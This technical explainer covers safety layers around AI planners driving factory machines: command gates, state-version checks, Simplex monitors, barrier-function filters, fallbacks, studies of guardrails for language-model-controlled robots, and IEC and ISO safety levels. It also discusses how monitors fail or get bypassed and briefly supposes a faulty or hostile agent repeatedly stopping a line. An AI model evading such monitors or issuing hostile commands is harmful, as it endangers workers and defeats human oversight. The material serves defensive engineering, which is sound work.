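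This exemption applies to stops requested by a planner or an operator's software. The emergency-stop button and the light curtain never depend on the gate, in line with Morrison's draft, which bans delaying a safety function. For the same reason, the draft criticises a related proposal that would reject a safety-critical command if the agent's trust level is too low. Under that rule, an identity problem could prevent a shutdown.

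The draft's wording is not entirely consistent. Its introduction lists an emergency stop among the actions that need an auditable link between user, command and authorisation. The two passages are compatible if software records who requested the stop but never delays the stop to do so.

Under this exemption, a faulty or hostile agent could keep stopping the line. In the robot cell, that would mean lost production, but staff can disconnect the agent. Lost production is usually preferable to a stop that fails when someone needs it.

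A stop also has to cancel earlier commands that are still on their way. D'Agati and colleagues held a restart command at the gate for 40 milliseconds and sent a stop up to 60 milliseconds after it. Without further protection, the gate released the restart after the stop in 238 of 330 trials. They then had the gate record the time of each stop and refuse any command for the same machine that the planner had decided on before the stop. With this rule, the gate released no restart after a stop in 330 trials. To restart the machine, the planner has to make a new decision that passes all the checks.

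### Select-before-operate in substations

Electrical substations already use some of these checks. Their switches can receive commands from a panel next to the equipment, a control room in the substation or a control centre in another city. The international standard IEC 61850 defines how these commands work, and IEC's *Communication networks and systems for power utility automation* gives guidance on authorisation, exclusive control and interlocking.

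In select-before-operate, a control program first sends a device a request to select a switch. The device reserves the switch for that program and confirms the selection. The program then sends a command to operate the switch, and the device checks the interlocks before moving it. An interlock could, for example, prevent a disconnector from opening while it carries a heavy current, because opening it then would cause an arc.

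A successful selection doesn't guarantee that the operation will go ahead. *Solution to redmine 7209*, from the standard's user group, UCAIug, includes a conformance test where the device should accept the selection and then refuse the operation if an interlock blocks it. The device can give "Blocked-by-interlocking" as the reason.

The standard also allows direct control, which skips the selection. According to *IEC 61850 control model*, from the documentation for the industrial control program WinCC OA, direct control cannot prevent conflicts when several programs send commands at once. In the robot cell, a reservation could stop the planner from changing the conveyor's speed while an operator is using it. The reservation would not stop someone from opening the door, so the PLC would still need its interlocks.

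Substation devices can also restrict which sources they accept commands from. In *Benefits of Implementing Control Authority in Substation Automation Systems*, Corna and Oliveira (2025) set a device to accept commands only from its own bay, the group of equipment around one circuit. The device carried out commands from the local panel and the local automatic controller, and blocked those from operators and automatic controllers at the station and remote levels.

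Every command carries a code that gives the sender's level and whether the sender is a person or an automatic system. The access rules treat people and automatic systems at the same level alike, so a plant that wants to allow a remote operator but not a remote AI agent needs an additional rule. The code cannot prove who sent the command, because it is just a setting in the sending program.

### A pause between the check and the effect

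A command can pass every check at the gate and still be wrong when it reaches the machine. Suppose the robot cell's operator pauses the line to clear a jam while a command to run the conveyor is on its way. The PLC holds the actual line state, and the gate reads a copy that arrives a few milliseconds later:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | The gate reads its copy, which still says "running" |
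| 1 ms | The PLC registers the pause and stops the line |
| 3 ms | The gate releases the command |
| 6 ms | The gate's copy changes to "paused" |
| 11 ms | The PLC carries out the command in its next scan and starts the conveyor |

The light curtain should still protect an operator who reaches through it. But the conveyor could crush the jammed part or start while someone works on it from another side.

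D'Agati and colleagues studied how the risk depends on where the last check is made. The gate can check commands against its own copy of the state. In their test, checking against a copy that never refreshed was fastest, but it let through every command that a change had made obsolete.

The gate can also read a shared store, a database that collects current values from controllers, operators and production software. In tests, this blocked the command whenever the store had recorded a change before the check. However, the command was typically released 1 to 2 milliseconds after the check on the main test system, and about 4 milliseconds after it on two small embedded boards.

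The store can check the conditions and record the authorisation in a single step, called an atomic commit, so that no update falls between the two. This gives investigators an exact order of events, but the command must still travel to the machine afterwards. The store also holds only a copy of the line state, because the PLC changes that state first.

The remaining option is for the PLC to make the check during the same scan that starts the conveyor. It can use an ordinary interlock, which checks whether the line is running now. It can also use a version-conditional command, which takes effect only if the line state has not changed since the gate read it.

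The comparison of these options used an emulated controller with a 10-millisecond scan. In the first set of trials, the line paused shortly after each command was submitted. In the second set, the line paused and then resumed. In the table, an "unconditional" command is one that the controller carries out without making its own check.

| Last check at the gate | Check in the controller | Acted on a paused line | Acted on a running line after a pause and resume |
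|---|---|---|---|
| Read the store | None (unconditional) | 567 of 1,100 | 277 of 1,000 |
| Atomic commit | None (unconditional) | 569 of 1,100 | 281 of 1,000 |
| Read the store | Interlock | 0 of 1,100 | 285 of 1,000 |
| Read the store | Version | 0 of 1,100 | 0 of 1,000 |

The researchers deliberately placed the pauses close to the commands, so the 567 failures don't mean that half of all commands in a factory would go wrong. The results are more informative about when a pause is dangerous. On the main system, the gate's check missed at least half of the pauses that came 6 to 16 milliseconds after submission. The same happened at 20 to 40 milliseconds over a local wireless network, and from 160 milliseconds onwards over a long-distance connection.

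The zeros in the table follow from the design, because no pause can come between the state check and the conveyor start when the PLC does both in the same scan. The trials confirm that the software worked as intended and that valid commands still got through. The researchers repeated the test with OpenPLC, which runs PLC code on an ordinary computer. There, about one in six unconditional commands acted on a paused line, compared with none of 180 for each type of controller check.

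As a rough calculation for the robot cell, suppose operators pause the line ten times in an eight-hour shift, at moments unrelated to the planner's commands. If a command waits 30 seconds for approval, the chance of a pause during the wait is about 1 in 100. The chance of a pause within a particular 10-millisecond interval is about 1 in 290,000. Checking the state again after the approval therefore removes most of the risk, and the PLC's check removes the rest. The risk left for the PLC's check is larger if the pause and the command have the same cause, such as a jam that leads the operator to pause the line and the planner to change its speed.

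Data from a real factory also suggest that long waits matter most. In a production log that D'Agati and colleagues analysed, fewer than 1% of decisions became outdated within a minute, except those the planner made just as a machine became idle. After an hour, the share was between 5% and 43%, depending on how the plant scheduled its work. The log came from one plant and cannot show changes within a minute, so it is weak evidence about pauses of milliseconds.

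### Detecting a pause that has already ended

The interlock failed in the second set of trials because the line had paused and was running again by the time the interlock checked it. To detect such a pause, the controller keeps a version number that increases whenever the line state changes.

Suppose the gate reads "running, version 41" and sends the command "start the conveyor, but only if the version is still 41". Before the PLC checks the command, the operator pauses the line, which changes the version to 42, and then resumes it, which changes the version to 43. The PLC rejects the command because the version is no longer 41.

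Such a refusal makes sense if the operator may have moved a part during the pause, because the planner's decision may then no longer match the state of the cell. For a command that depends only on the present state, such as switching on a warning light, an interlock is enough. Plant staff have to decide which commands an interruption should cancel.

Version numbers also work at the gate. In another test, the researchers paused and resumed the line while the gate was waiting to make its check. The gate released all 250 affected commands without version numbers and none with them. A conventional policy engine, a program that evaluates access rules, had the same results with and without version numbers.

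The protection depends on several conditions:

- The controller must be the only component that writes the state.
- The version must change whenever a relevant value changes, and the gate must receive the value and its version together.
- The check and the start of the action must happen in the same scan.
- A version number must never return while an old command could still use it.

The researchers' PLC program would not meet the last condition in long-term use. Its version number restarts at zero after a reboot, and its counter wraps around after about 327 seconds. A real installation needs a larger counter and a stored number that increases with every restart.

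A PLC can guarantee only the state it controls. If a command also depends on a recipe in the plant's production software, the PLC has only a copy of the recipe, and a change to the original can still reach the PLC after it has released the command.

The experiments were also limited to software controllers without physical inputs or outputs, and in the OpenPLC test the "effect" was a changed number in memory. The researchers assumed that senders could be faulty but not malicious, and their gate didn't verify senders' identities. They don't claim that the gate ensures physical safety, which remains the task of the safety controller. The gate still hasn't been tested with a physical PLC on a factory network.

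### When a version refuses good commands

Version checks can also block commands that are still valid. If one version number covers the whole cell, it changes whenever any sensor reports a new value. A new temperature reading could then block a conveyor command that doesn't depend on temperature.

The probability of such a false refusal depends on λ, the number of updates per second that change the version, and Δ, the time between reading the version and comparing it. For updates at random times, the chance that none arrives during Δ is exp(−λΔ), so the probability of a false refusal is:

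*P* = 1 − exp(−λΔ)

For updates at regular intervals, the probability is the share of each interval that Δ covers:

*P* = min(1, λΔ)

The formulas give the following results for an illustrative Δ of 6.4 milliseconds. The last column shows the rates D'Agati and colleagues measured on their main test system with one version for all values.

| Updates per second | λΔ | Random updates | Regular updates | Measured |
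|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.128 | 12.0% | 12.8% | 12% |
| 100 | 0.64 | 47.3% | 64% | 64% |

At 20 updates a second, the formulas almost agree because two updates rarely fall within the same 6.4 milliseconds. At 100 a second, random updates often come close together and leave longer gaps in which a command can pass, while regular updates leave no such gaps. The close match with the measurements doesn't test the formulas, because 6.4 milliseconds is an illustrative value that the study doesn't report as that system's delay.

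The researchers tested the formulas with delays they had measured. On most systems, the better of the two formulas was within 3.5 to 6.7 percentage points of the observed rate of false refusals. On the embedded boards, the error reached almost 13 points, usually because the formula predicted too few refusals. Choosing the better formula after seeing the results also makes the fit look closer than it would for a prediction made in advance. The formulas are useful for estimating whether false refusals will be a problem, but plant operators should measure the actual rate.

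Engineers can reduce false refusals by making the version cover only what the command reads. In another test, the controller held the line state and three unrelated values that changed rapidly. When one version covered all of them, the controller refused between 37% and 100% of valid commands, depending on how fast the values changed. When the version covered only the line state, the controller refused none of 800 valid commands at any speed. In both cases, it still blocked every command after a pause and resume.

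Even a value that the command does read can change without affecting the decision. If the tank's heater may run below 85 °C, a change from 60.1 to 60.2 °C doesn't matter. The version should change only when the answer to "is the temperature below 85 °C?" changes. The researchers tested this on recorded data from a hydraulic machine whose pressure never crossed its limit. A version that changed with every pressure reading caused 37% of valid commands to fail, while one that changed only with the answer caused none to.

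The store has to recompute these answers after each relevant update. It kept up with 100 updates a second when there were ten conditions, but with 10,000 conditions the simplest design managed only about five updates a second and typically took 206 milliseconds for each. A single robot cell is unlikely to need that many conditions, but a store for a whole factory might.

### Confirming the effect and reporting a refusal

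A released command may still fail because a fuse blows, a motor jams, or the connection breaks before the PLC replies. The gate should therefore wait for a measurement that confirms the effect, preferably from a sensor independent of the command's path. Morrison's draft recommends such a reading when the controlled function has a safety integrity level of 2 or higher.

IEC 61850 has a similar option called enhanced security. In the substation controller described in *Bay control REC650 2.2*, normal security evaluates only the command, while enhanced security also monitors the resulting position of the switch. The sequence ends with a message that reports success or gives a reason for failure. The reasons in *Line distance protection REL650 2.2 IEC* distinguish a switch that never started to move from one that stopped partway or returned to its original position.

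If no confirmation arrives, the gate should report the outcome as unknown. According to Morrison's draft, calling it a refusal would be worse than calling it a success, because a refusal implies that nothing reached the machine. The draft also rules out asking the agent what happened. A retry counts as a new command and needs a new approval if the original command did.

Retries are especially risky for commands that add to an earlier effect. Repeating "set the conveyor to 100 RPM" makes no difference, but repeating "open the inlet valve for 30 seconds" could double the amount of liquid in the tank. Engineers should prefer commands that state the final value. Each command should also carry a unique number, so that a repeated message returns the earlier result instead of triggering a second action.

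When the gate refuses a command, its report should include the check that failed, the rule and its version, and the value the gate used and its age. It should also confirm that nothing reached the machine and indicate whether a retry could succeed. For the robot cell, a useful report would be "light curtain blocked, reading 12 ms old, nothing sent to the PLC, request a new plan when the curtain is clear". If the sender lacks authority for the command, the gate should log the complete reason but send back less detail, because a full explanation could help an attacker.

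### Choosing where to check

The best place for the last check depends on how quickly the relevant state can change. At its fastest permitted heating rate, the tank warms by less than 0.001 °C in 10 milliseconds, so checking the temperature in the store is enough for a heating command. A door or a pause button can change state in that time, so the robot cell also needs a check in the PLC.

| Place of the last check | What it blocks | What can still get through | Where it fits |
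|---|---|---|---|
| The gate's own copy | Changes that have reached the copy | Any change that has not reached it | Early screening, never as the only check |
| Shared store, current values only | Conditions that are false in the store at the time of the check | A change just after the check; a pause that has already ended | Slow values such as the tank's temperature |
| Shared store with versions | Relevant changes in the store since the first check, including a pause that has ended | A change just after the check | Commands that wait for approval or depend on several systems |
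| Atomic commit with versions | Relevant changes recorded before the commit | A change just after the commit, although the log reveals it | Plants that need an exact record for investigations |
| Interlock in the controller | Conditions that are false when the command takes effect | A pause that has already ended; changes in other systems | Commands that depend only on the present state, such as a closed door |
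| Version check in the controller | Any change in the covered state since the gate read it | Changes in other systems | Restarts and other commands that an interruption should cancel |

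## Keeping the machine within limits while it acts

A command can pass every check at release and still cause harm, because the action it starts continues after the last check. In the robot cell, "move to the loading position" takes about three seconds, during which a worker can walk up to the cell or a part can slip in the gripper. Heating the tank from 20 °C to its 80 °C setpoint takes half an hour. If someone drains part of the tank during that time, the heater warms the remaining liquid faster.

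The figures behind the limits can also be wrong. The engineers may have assumed that the robot brakes at 2 m/s², when its worn brakes can slow it at only 1.5 m/s². A check at release can't reveal this if it uses the same figure, so something must compare the machine with its limits throughout the movement and be able to take over.

### The Simplex arrangement

Run-time assurance means monitoring a complex controller while it runs and overriding it with a simpler, trusted one when the system nears a limit. The Simplex architecture is a well-known design for this. It was 20 years old when *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) adapted it to systems with many components.

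In the robot cell, the complex controller would be the AI planner together with the software that turns its requests into motion. Nobody has to prove that this part is safe. The fallback is a simple controller that engineers have verified, for example one that brakes the robot along its current path. Between them sits a monitor, which engineers also have to verify. It repeats the same steps in every control cycle, for example every 10 milliseconds:

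1. The complex controller proposes its next command.
2. The monitor reads the robot's position and speed and the distance to any obstacle.
3. It calculates what would happen if the complex controller kept control for one more cycle and the fallback then took over.
4. If the robot would stay within its limits, the proposed command goes through. Otherwise the fallback takes over now.
5. Once the robot is well inside its limits again, the monitor may return control to the complex controller.

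The third step is the switching rule that *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes. The rule lets a command through only if the fallback could still keep the robot safe afterwards. If the fallback can keep the robot safe at the start, it can therefore do so at every later point, whatever the complex controller proposes.

However, the rule works only if the monitor and the fallback run in every cycle. If they share a computer with the planner, an operating system crash takes away the robot's controller and its protection at the same time. They should run on separate hardware that stops the robot when their signal disappears.

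### When the fallback can still help

A recoverable state is one from which the fallback can still keep the system within its limits. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes such states from those that merely satisfy the limits now. A robot moving at full speed 1 cm from a barrier hasn't hit it yet, but can no longer brake in time.

Suppose the robot moves towards a fixed barrier 0.25 m away and brakes at 2 m/s², its rate with the heavier gripper. With speed *v*, braking rate *b* and distance *d*, it stops in time if *v*²/(2*b*) ≤ *d*. The highest recoverable speed is:

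*v* = √(2*bd*) = √(2 × 2 × 0.25) = 1.0 m/s

This assumes that braking starts immediately. With a delay τ of 0.1 seconds, the robot first covers another *v*τ at its old speed, so the condition becomes *v*τ + *v*²/(2*b*) ≤ *d*. The highest recoverable speed is then:

*v* = −*b*τ + √(*b*²τ² + 2*bd*) = −0.2 + √1.04 ≈ 0.82 m/s

If the engineers forget the delay and let the robot approach at 1.0 m/s, it covers 0.1 m before it starts to brake and hits the barrier at about 0.63 m/s. If the complex controller can accelerate the robot at 1 m/s² during the 0.1 s delay, even 0.82 m/s is too fast, and the limit falls to about 0.73 m/s.

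The recoverable speed also falls as the robot gets closer:

| Distance to the barrier | No delay | 0.1 s delay, constant speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.82 m/s |
| 0.10 m | 0.63 m/s | 0.46 m/s |
| 0.05 m | 0.45 m/s | 0.29 m/s |

The record for the heavier gripper permits 0.8 m/s. The machine can recover from that speed at 0.25 m but not at 0.10 m, so a monitor that checks speed only against the registered maximum would miss the danger.

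A formula is enough for a robot and a flat barrier, but more complicated machines need other methods. One is to calculate the region of recoverable states in advance and shrink it by the most that the state can change in one cycle. Another is to predict during operation, as in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), where software repeatedly calculates every position an autonomous vehicle could reach within a short time. If any of these overlaps an obstacle or a position another vehicle could reach, the fallback takes over.

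Prediction can adapt to changing surroundings, but it needs more computing power, and a late result is useless. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) recommends Simplex for small real-time computers partly for this reason. It also points out that the switching rule depends on how well engineers can describe the region from which the fallback can recover. The fallback interrupts harmless movements if they draw this region too small, and takes over too late to help if they draw it too large.

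### What the aviation standard requires

Aviation has a published standard for this kind of design. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), or F3269-21, covers drones with functions, including machine learning, that did not go through the usual aerospace assurance process. It replaced a 2017 edition, and ASTM lists it as active.

The standard extends Simplex with an input manager, which checks incoming data for range, format and consistency before the monitor or the fallback uses them. It also distinguishes an outer boundary from an inner one, the trigger threshold. Crossing the outer boundary means that the protection has failed, so the fallback has to start at the trigger threshold, just as the tank's trip comes before its safety limit.

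Several of the requirements would suit a factory as well:

- Designers must quantify every delay from the sensor input to the end of the recovery.
- The fallback's output must be ready at the moment the monitor selects it.
- Switching between controllers must not cause a harmful jolt.
- Designers must detect and handle failures of the monitor, switch and fallback themselves.

Designers must also work out where the protection applies. ASTM defines this coverage as the states in which the monitor can detect trouble and a fallback can deal with it. Suppose the robot cell's scanner has a blind spot behind the conveyor, and engineers verified the braking only for parts up to 3 kg. The monitor would miss a person in the blind spot, even though the robot could stop in time. If the robot were carrying a 5 kg part, the monitor would detect a person elsewhere in the cell, but the robot might stop too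 late. Both cases lie outside the coverage, so the plant must not run the cell in either.

The standard's main example is a system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground, which the US Air Force has fielded on F-16s. The unverified "controller" is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. When impact is imminent, the system takes control, then gives it back once the aircraft is clear of the terrain. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the fallback as a fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull-up. The system has to wait until late because intervening early would disrupt pilots who need to fly low on purpose.

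According to the standard, one benefit of run-time assurance is that a company can update the complex function after certification with fewer changes to the approval. But the standard advises designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed complex function. A planner that keeps triggering the fallback is performing poorly, even if nobody gets hurt.

### Changing a command as little as possible

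Simplex discards the complex controller's command when the fallback takes over, although a small correction would often be enough. A filter can use a control barrier function to calculate that correction.

Engineers choose a function *h* of the machine's state *x* that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. In its simplest form, the condition on a command *u* is:

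d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α *h*(*x*)

The left side is the rate at which *h* changes under the command, and α is a positive constant that the engineers choose. *h* can fall quickly when the machine is far inside the safe set but cannot fall at the edge, where *h* is zero, so a machine that starts inside the set stays inside.

For a slow arm that follows speed commands almost immediately, *h* can be the arm's distance from the barrier. Moving towards the barrier at speed *v* reduces *h* at the rate *v*, so the condition becomes *v* ≤ α*h*. If α is 2 per second and the barrier is 0.25 m away, the arm may approach at up to 0.5 m/s.

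The filter then looks for the permitted command closest to the requested one:

minimise |*u* − *u*requested|² subject to the condition above

If the planner requests 0.6 m/s towards the barrier and 0.4 m/s along it, the filter reduces the first speed to 0.5 m/s and does not change the second. A request for 0.3 m/s towards the barrier goes through unchanged.

A faster or heavier robot can't change its speed immediately, so its barrier function has to include braking. The engineers can use *h* = 2*bd* − *v*², which is zero exactly at the recoverable speed without delay. The filter now limits the acceleration *a* instead of the speed:

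*a* ≤ α*h*/(2*v*) − *b*

With α = 5 per second, a braking rate of 2 m/s² and the barrier 0.25 m away, the limits are:

| Speed towards the barrier | *h* | What the filter permits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.75 | Acceleration up to 1.75 m/s² |
| 0.8 m/s | 0.36 | Braking at 0.875 m/s² or harder |
| 1.0 m/s | 0 | Only full braking, at 2 m/s² |

The robot therefore starts to brake gently before it needs to brake hard. With a larger α, it would brake later and more sharply.

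The guarantee is mathematical, and it applies to the machine in the equations. Bensalem and colleagues note that it weakens when assumptions about the environment stop holding during operation. In this example it depends on several things:

- The model has to include the delays. The last formula leaves them out, so a real filter needs an extra margin.
- The distance has to be correct. If the sensor can be wrong by 3 cm, the engineers should subtract 3 cm from every reading.
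- The brakes have to be strong enough. At 1.0 m/s and 0.25 m, a robot that brakes at 1.5 m/s² instead of 2 m/s² hits the barrier at 0.5 m/s, although the filter requested the correct braking.
- The barrier has to stay where it is. If it is a person walking towards the robot, *h* keeps falling even when the robot stands still, which is why the separation distance includes the person's own movement.

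A filter can also chatter, switching rapidly between correcting the command and leaving it alone. This shakes the robot and wears its motors and gears faster. For a cell like the example, it makes sense to use a filter for small corrections, with simple braking as a fallback. The safety controller remains separate from both.

### Stop, slow down, hold or hand over

A fallback doesn't have to be a stop. Each response depends on something that can itself fail:

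| Response | Where it fits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A robot arm close to a person | A hanging load swings; a process that makes its own heat continues without control |
| Slow down | A person who is still some distance away | The gap closes faster than the machine slows |
| Hold | An arm that supports a heavy part; a tank that must stay warm | Holding needs power, working sensors and a working controller |
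| Hand over | A problem that needs human judgement and leaves time for it | The operator is busy, absent or has too little information |

Many AI guardrails, the filters around a model, can only refuse the model's output. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues argue that refusing can also be dangerous. If a guardrail blocks the steering command of a car heading for an obstacle, the car still hits the obstacle. They trained a small language model to predict which actions lead to harm and to supply safer ones. In simulated driving, online shopping and driver assistance, this model was safer and did the tasks better than filters that only block. Because the fallback is a learned model, it approximates the safest action, with no proof that the action is safe. It could improve the commands that reach the monitor, but it shouldn't be the last protection for a machine that can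 injure someone.

The same objection applies to stopping. If an overhead crane carrying a load on a 4 m cable at 1 m/s stops dead, the load swings forward by about 0.64 m and could hit someone whom the crane itself would have missed. The load takes about 4 seconds to swing forward and back. If the crane instead slows down evenly over 4 seconds, the load hangs almost still at the end. But the crane then needs 2 m to stop, so the monitor has to switch at least 2 m before the limit.

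An exothermic reaction, one that releases heat, is a harder case because the danger continues after every motor has stopped. Suppose the mixing tank holds such a reaction at 80 °C. The reaction heats the liquid by 1.5 °C a minute, and a cooling jacket can cool it by 2 °C a minute. If the fallback switches everything off, including the cooling pump, the liquid reaches 95 °C within ten minutes, and probably sooner, since most reactions speed up as they get hotter. A better fallback shuts the inlet valve and switches the heater off but keeps the mixer and the cooling running, so the temperature falls by 0.5 °C a minute.

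Despite these cases, stopping is still normally the right choice for a robot arm beside a person, because a stationary arm with working brakes doesn't depend on anything else working to stay safe. Engineers have to choose the fallback separately for each hazard. They start by identifying the state in which that hazard is under control, then work out which states the fallback can bring the machine there from and how long the machine can stay.

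Designers also have to ask what the fallback depends on. Cooling needs electricity, so the reaction tank needs a backup power supply or another way to stop the reaction if the pump fails. A fallback that needs the planner, the plant's network or a sensor is a poor choice if the monitor would select it when that same component fails.

When there are several fallbacks, ASTM requires them to be ranked by priority, for example so that the system chooses the available one with the lowest risk. The crane could normally slow down over 4 seconds and stop at once only if a person stood directly in its path. A fallback should also report when it isn't available, so that the monitor can choose another before the machine gets close to the limit.

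ASTM allows a human to act as the fallback, but if the operator takes 30 seconds to understand the situation, a robot moving at 0.8 m/s could travel 24 m before anyone intervenes. A handover should therefore begin with an automatic stop or hold that remains safe for as long as the operator may need.

### Recent tests with AI-driven robots

Three recent studies report how well added layers of supervision worked for AI-controlled robots. Their percentages measure different things, so readers can't use the table to rank the methods.

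| Study | Setting | Comparison | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboGuard | Simulation, 210 tests in each condition | 92.3% of unsafe plans went ahead | 2.3%; 5.2% in the hardest condition |
| RoboGuard | Physical robot, 35 harmful tasks | 100% went ahead | 0% |
| Embodied-agent governance | Simulation, 1,000 trials per method and task | The robot continued after 100% of violations | 22.2% |
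| Three-agent assembly cell | Simulation, 10,000 episodes | 2.1% of anomalies detected | 99.6% |

RoboGuard, described in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025), checks the plans of robots controlled by a language model. It starts from general rules, such as not harming anyone. A second language model, which never receives the user's instructions, applies these rules to the robot's current map and writes the resulting specific rules in temporal logic, a formal language for what may happen and in what order. A conventional program then checks the plan against these specific rules and, if the plan breaks one, replaces it with a plan that satisfies them.

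The researchers prove that the program always enforces the rules it receives. The remaining failures came from the language model, which sometimes left out a rule or wrote the wrong one. To write the right rules, it had to recognise, for example, that a hammer can be a weapon. Step-by-step reasoning helped considerably, and in one test it cut the rate at which unsafe plans went ahead from 12.8% to 4.3%.

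The physical test used a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot. RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful tasks and allowed all 10 safe ones. Its check can adapt as the surroundings change. When the robot was told to find a person and drive into them, its map showed nobody at first, and RoboGuard let it explore. Once the robot's sensors had found a person, RoboGuard added a rule against driving towards them.

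Zero failures in 35 attempts is a good result, but the sample is small. Even if the attempts were independent, the true failure rate could be as high as about 8%. The attempts also covered only seven tasks, each worded five ways. The researchers say they could create harder situations in simulation than with the robot. RoboGuard also needs an accurate map, and its kind of logic may not suit cases where the robot's dynamics matter. It could keep a robot from planning a route through a person, but the braking calculation would still be needed.

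Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, tested a supervision layer that checks each robot action beforehand, monitors it while it runs, and can pause, stop or reverse it, or call a human. They simulated a UR5e, a six-jointed industrial arm, on a mobile base. The layer blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions, but so did two simpler methods that only check beforehand. It outperformed them while actions were running. When the researchers introduced violations such as too much force or a person too close to the robot, the layer detected 61.3% of them, and unsafe continuation fell from 100% to 22.2%.

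The detection figure says little about real sensors. The researchers had set the simulated watcher to notice a violation with a fixed probability, which averaged 60% across their four environments, and the result was close to that setting. They point out that a watcher gets another chance in every cycle. If it notices a violation with probability *s* each time, independently, it succeeds within *k* cycles with probability:

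1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

For *s* = 0.6, the probability of detecting the person at least once is 84% after two cycles and about 94% after three. But if a pallet blocks the camera, every cycle misses the person for the same reason, so repeating the check doesn't help.

The comparison also put RoboGuard at a disadvantage. Qin and colleagues built a "RoboGuard-style" method with no checks after the start, so it was bound to miss every later violation. The original RoboGuard updates its rules while the robot moves, as the test with the Jackal showed. The study is more useful as an argument for monitoring than as a measure of how much one product outperforms another. Qin and colleagues leave tests on real robots to future work.

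The largest reported effects come from *Managed Autonomy at Runtime* (Ramaswamy and Wang, 2026). The system gives each agent one of five levels of permission, called gears, and falls back to another level when something goes wrong. Some actions also require several agents to agree. In 10,000 simulated episodes of an assembly cell with three UR5 arms, the system detected 99.6% of anomalies, compared with 2.1% for a single-agent baseline, and did so 3.5 times faster. The sizes of the simulated faults came from NIST measurements of robot arms losing accuracy.

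Realistic fault sizes make the simulation more relevant, but its baseline misses 98% of anomalies and is easy to beat. A comparison with a competent conventional monitor would be more useful to an engineer. The detection rate also means little without a false-alarm rate. The paper's proof that the arms never collide depends on its stated assumptions, as a barrier function's guarantee does.

The Jackal results are the only ones here that involved a physical machine, and they concern the choice of a plan. They don't show whether a monitor can stop a heavy arm a few centimetres from a limit. To find that out, a plant needs to run stop tests on its own equipment.

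### Signs of a badly set monitor

Frequent needless stops are the easiest monitoring problem to notice. Even a very small error rate can cause them because a monitor makes so many checks. At 100 checks a second, it makes 2.88 million in an eight-hour shift. If one check in a million gives a false alarm, the cell stops about three times per shift. Operators may then bypass the monitor, which is worse than having a slightly less sensitive one.

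Requiring two alarms in a row removes most random errors. It also delays the response by 10 milliseconds. A robot at 0.8 m/s travels 8 mm in that time, so the engineers have to add 8 mm to the margin. If the stops come in quick bursts, the monitor is probably returning control too early. It could, for example, take over at 0.82 m/s but return control only below 0.7 m/s.

Late switching is harder to notice, because the machine may still stop in time. The log should record how much room remained after each intervention. If engineers predicted 5 cm and the robot stopped 1 cm from the barrier, the brakes are weaker or the delay is longer than they assumed. Another sign of late switching is that the safety controller often stops the robot before the monitor reacts. The monitor should normally act first, and engineers shouldn't treat the safety controller's success as evidence that the monitor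 works.

If a fallback has never run, the planner may be behaving well, or the monitor may be failing to detect problems or have a threshold too loose to trigger it. While the fallback goes unused, a brake can wear or a valve can stick without anyone noticing. The engineers should trigger the fallback on purpose at regular intervals, first at low speed and then at the highest permitted speed and payload, with nobody in the cell. They can fill the tank with water, simulate a high temperature reading, and check that the heater switches off while the mixer keeps turning.

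## Standards, laws and the evidence they ask for

An assessor judges whether a machine's protections are good enough for people to run it. For the robot cell, the assessor could be the plant's own safety engineer, a certification company or a government inspector. No single standard covers the whole path from a planner's request to a moving conveyor, so the assessor has to combine several documents with different rules on what evidence is acceptable.

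Most of these documents are voluntary until a law, licence or contract makes them compulsory, as a US reactor licence does with its technical specifications. In the EU, if the European Commission lists a standard as "harmonised" for a law, authorities presume that a product built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

### How rarely may a safety function fail?

IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety functions that use electronics or software. It grades them by safety integrity level (SIL). If a function has to act at most once a year, the level limits the probability that it fails when needed. If it acts more often or works continuously, the level limits the rate of dangerous failures. The 2010 edition gives these bands:

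| SIL | Failures of a function that rarely has to act | Dangerous failures of a function that acts often or continuously |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 demands | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million hours |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 demands | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million hours |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 demands | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million hours |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 demands | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion hours |

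Suppose faults in the tank's heating would overheat the liquid once every ten years if nothing stopped them, and the owner accepts a vapour release at most once every 1,000 years. The separate temperature switch may then fail on at most 1 in 100 demands, so it must reach SIL 2.

IEC 61511 applies the same levels to process plants. It requires a written specification for each safety function, including its trip setting, response time, safe state and test interval. It also lets engineers claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk for protection in the ordinary control system. The tank's command gate would normally fall under this limit. The owner needs a hundredfold reduction, so the gate couldn't replace the switch even if it had never failed in a test.

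For machines such as the robot cell, engineers often use ISO 13849-1, which has five performance levels from a to e. They choose the level based on how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether those people could avoid the harm. The robot arm could cause a permanent injury and the worker loads the conveyor all day, but a worker who sees the arm coming has some chance to step back. This gives level d, which has the same failure band as SIL 2 for continuous operation.

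The standard also sets requirements for the structure of the safety function. At level d, engineers usually choose a design in which the function still works after a single fault. For example, if one of the light curtain's two output channels sticks at "clear", the other must still stop the robot.

### How much can tests support?

If a switch fails with probability *p* each time it has to act, and the demands are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To support a failure probability below *p* with 95% confidence, engineers need enough successes to make this chance 5% or less:

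(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

For *p* = 0.01, the formula gives 299 demands without a failure. It also gives the 8% limit on RoboGuard's failure rate after 35 harmful tasks without a failure.

For a function that works continuously, with λ dangerous failures per hour, the chance of no failure in *T* hours is exp(−λ*T*). The condition becomes:

*T* ≥ −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ

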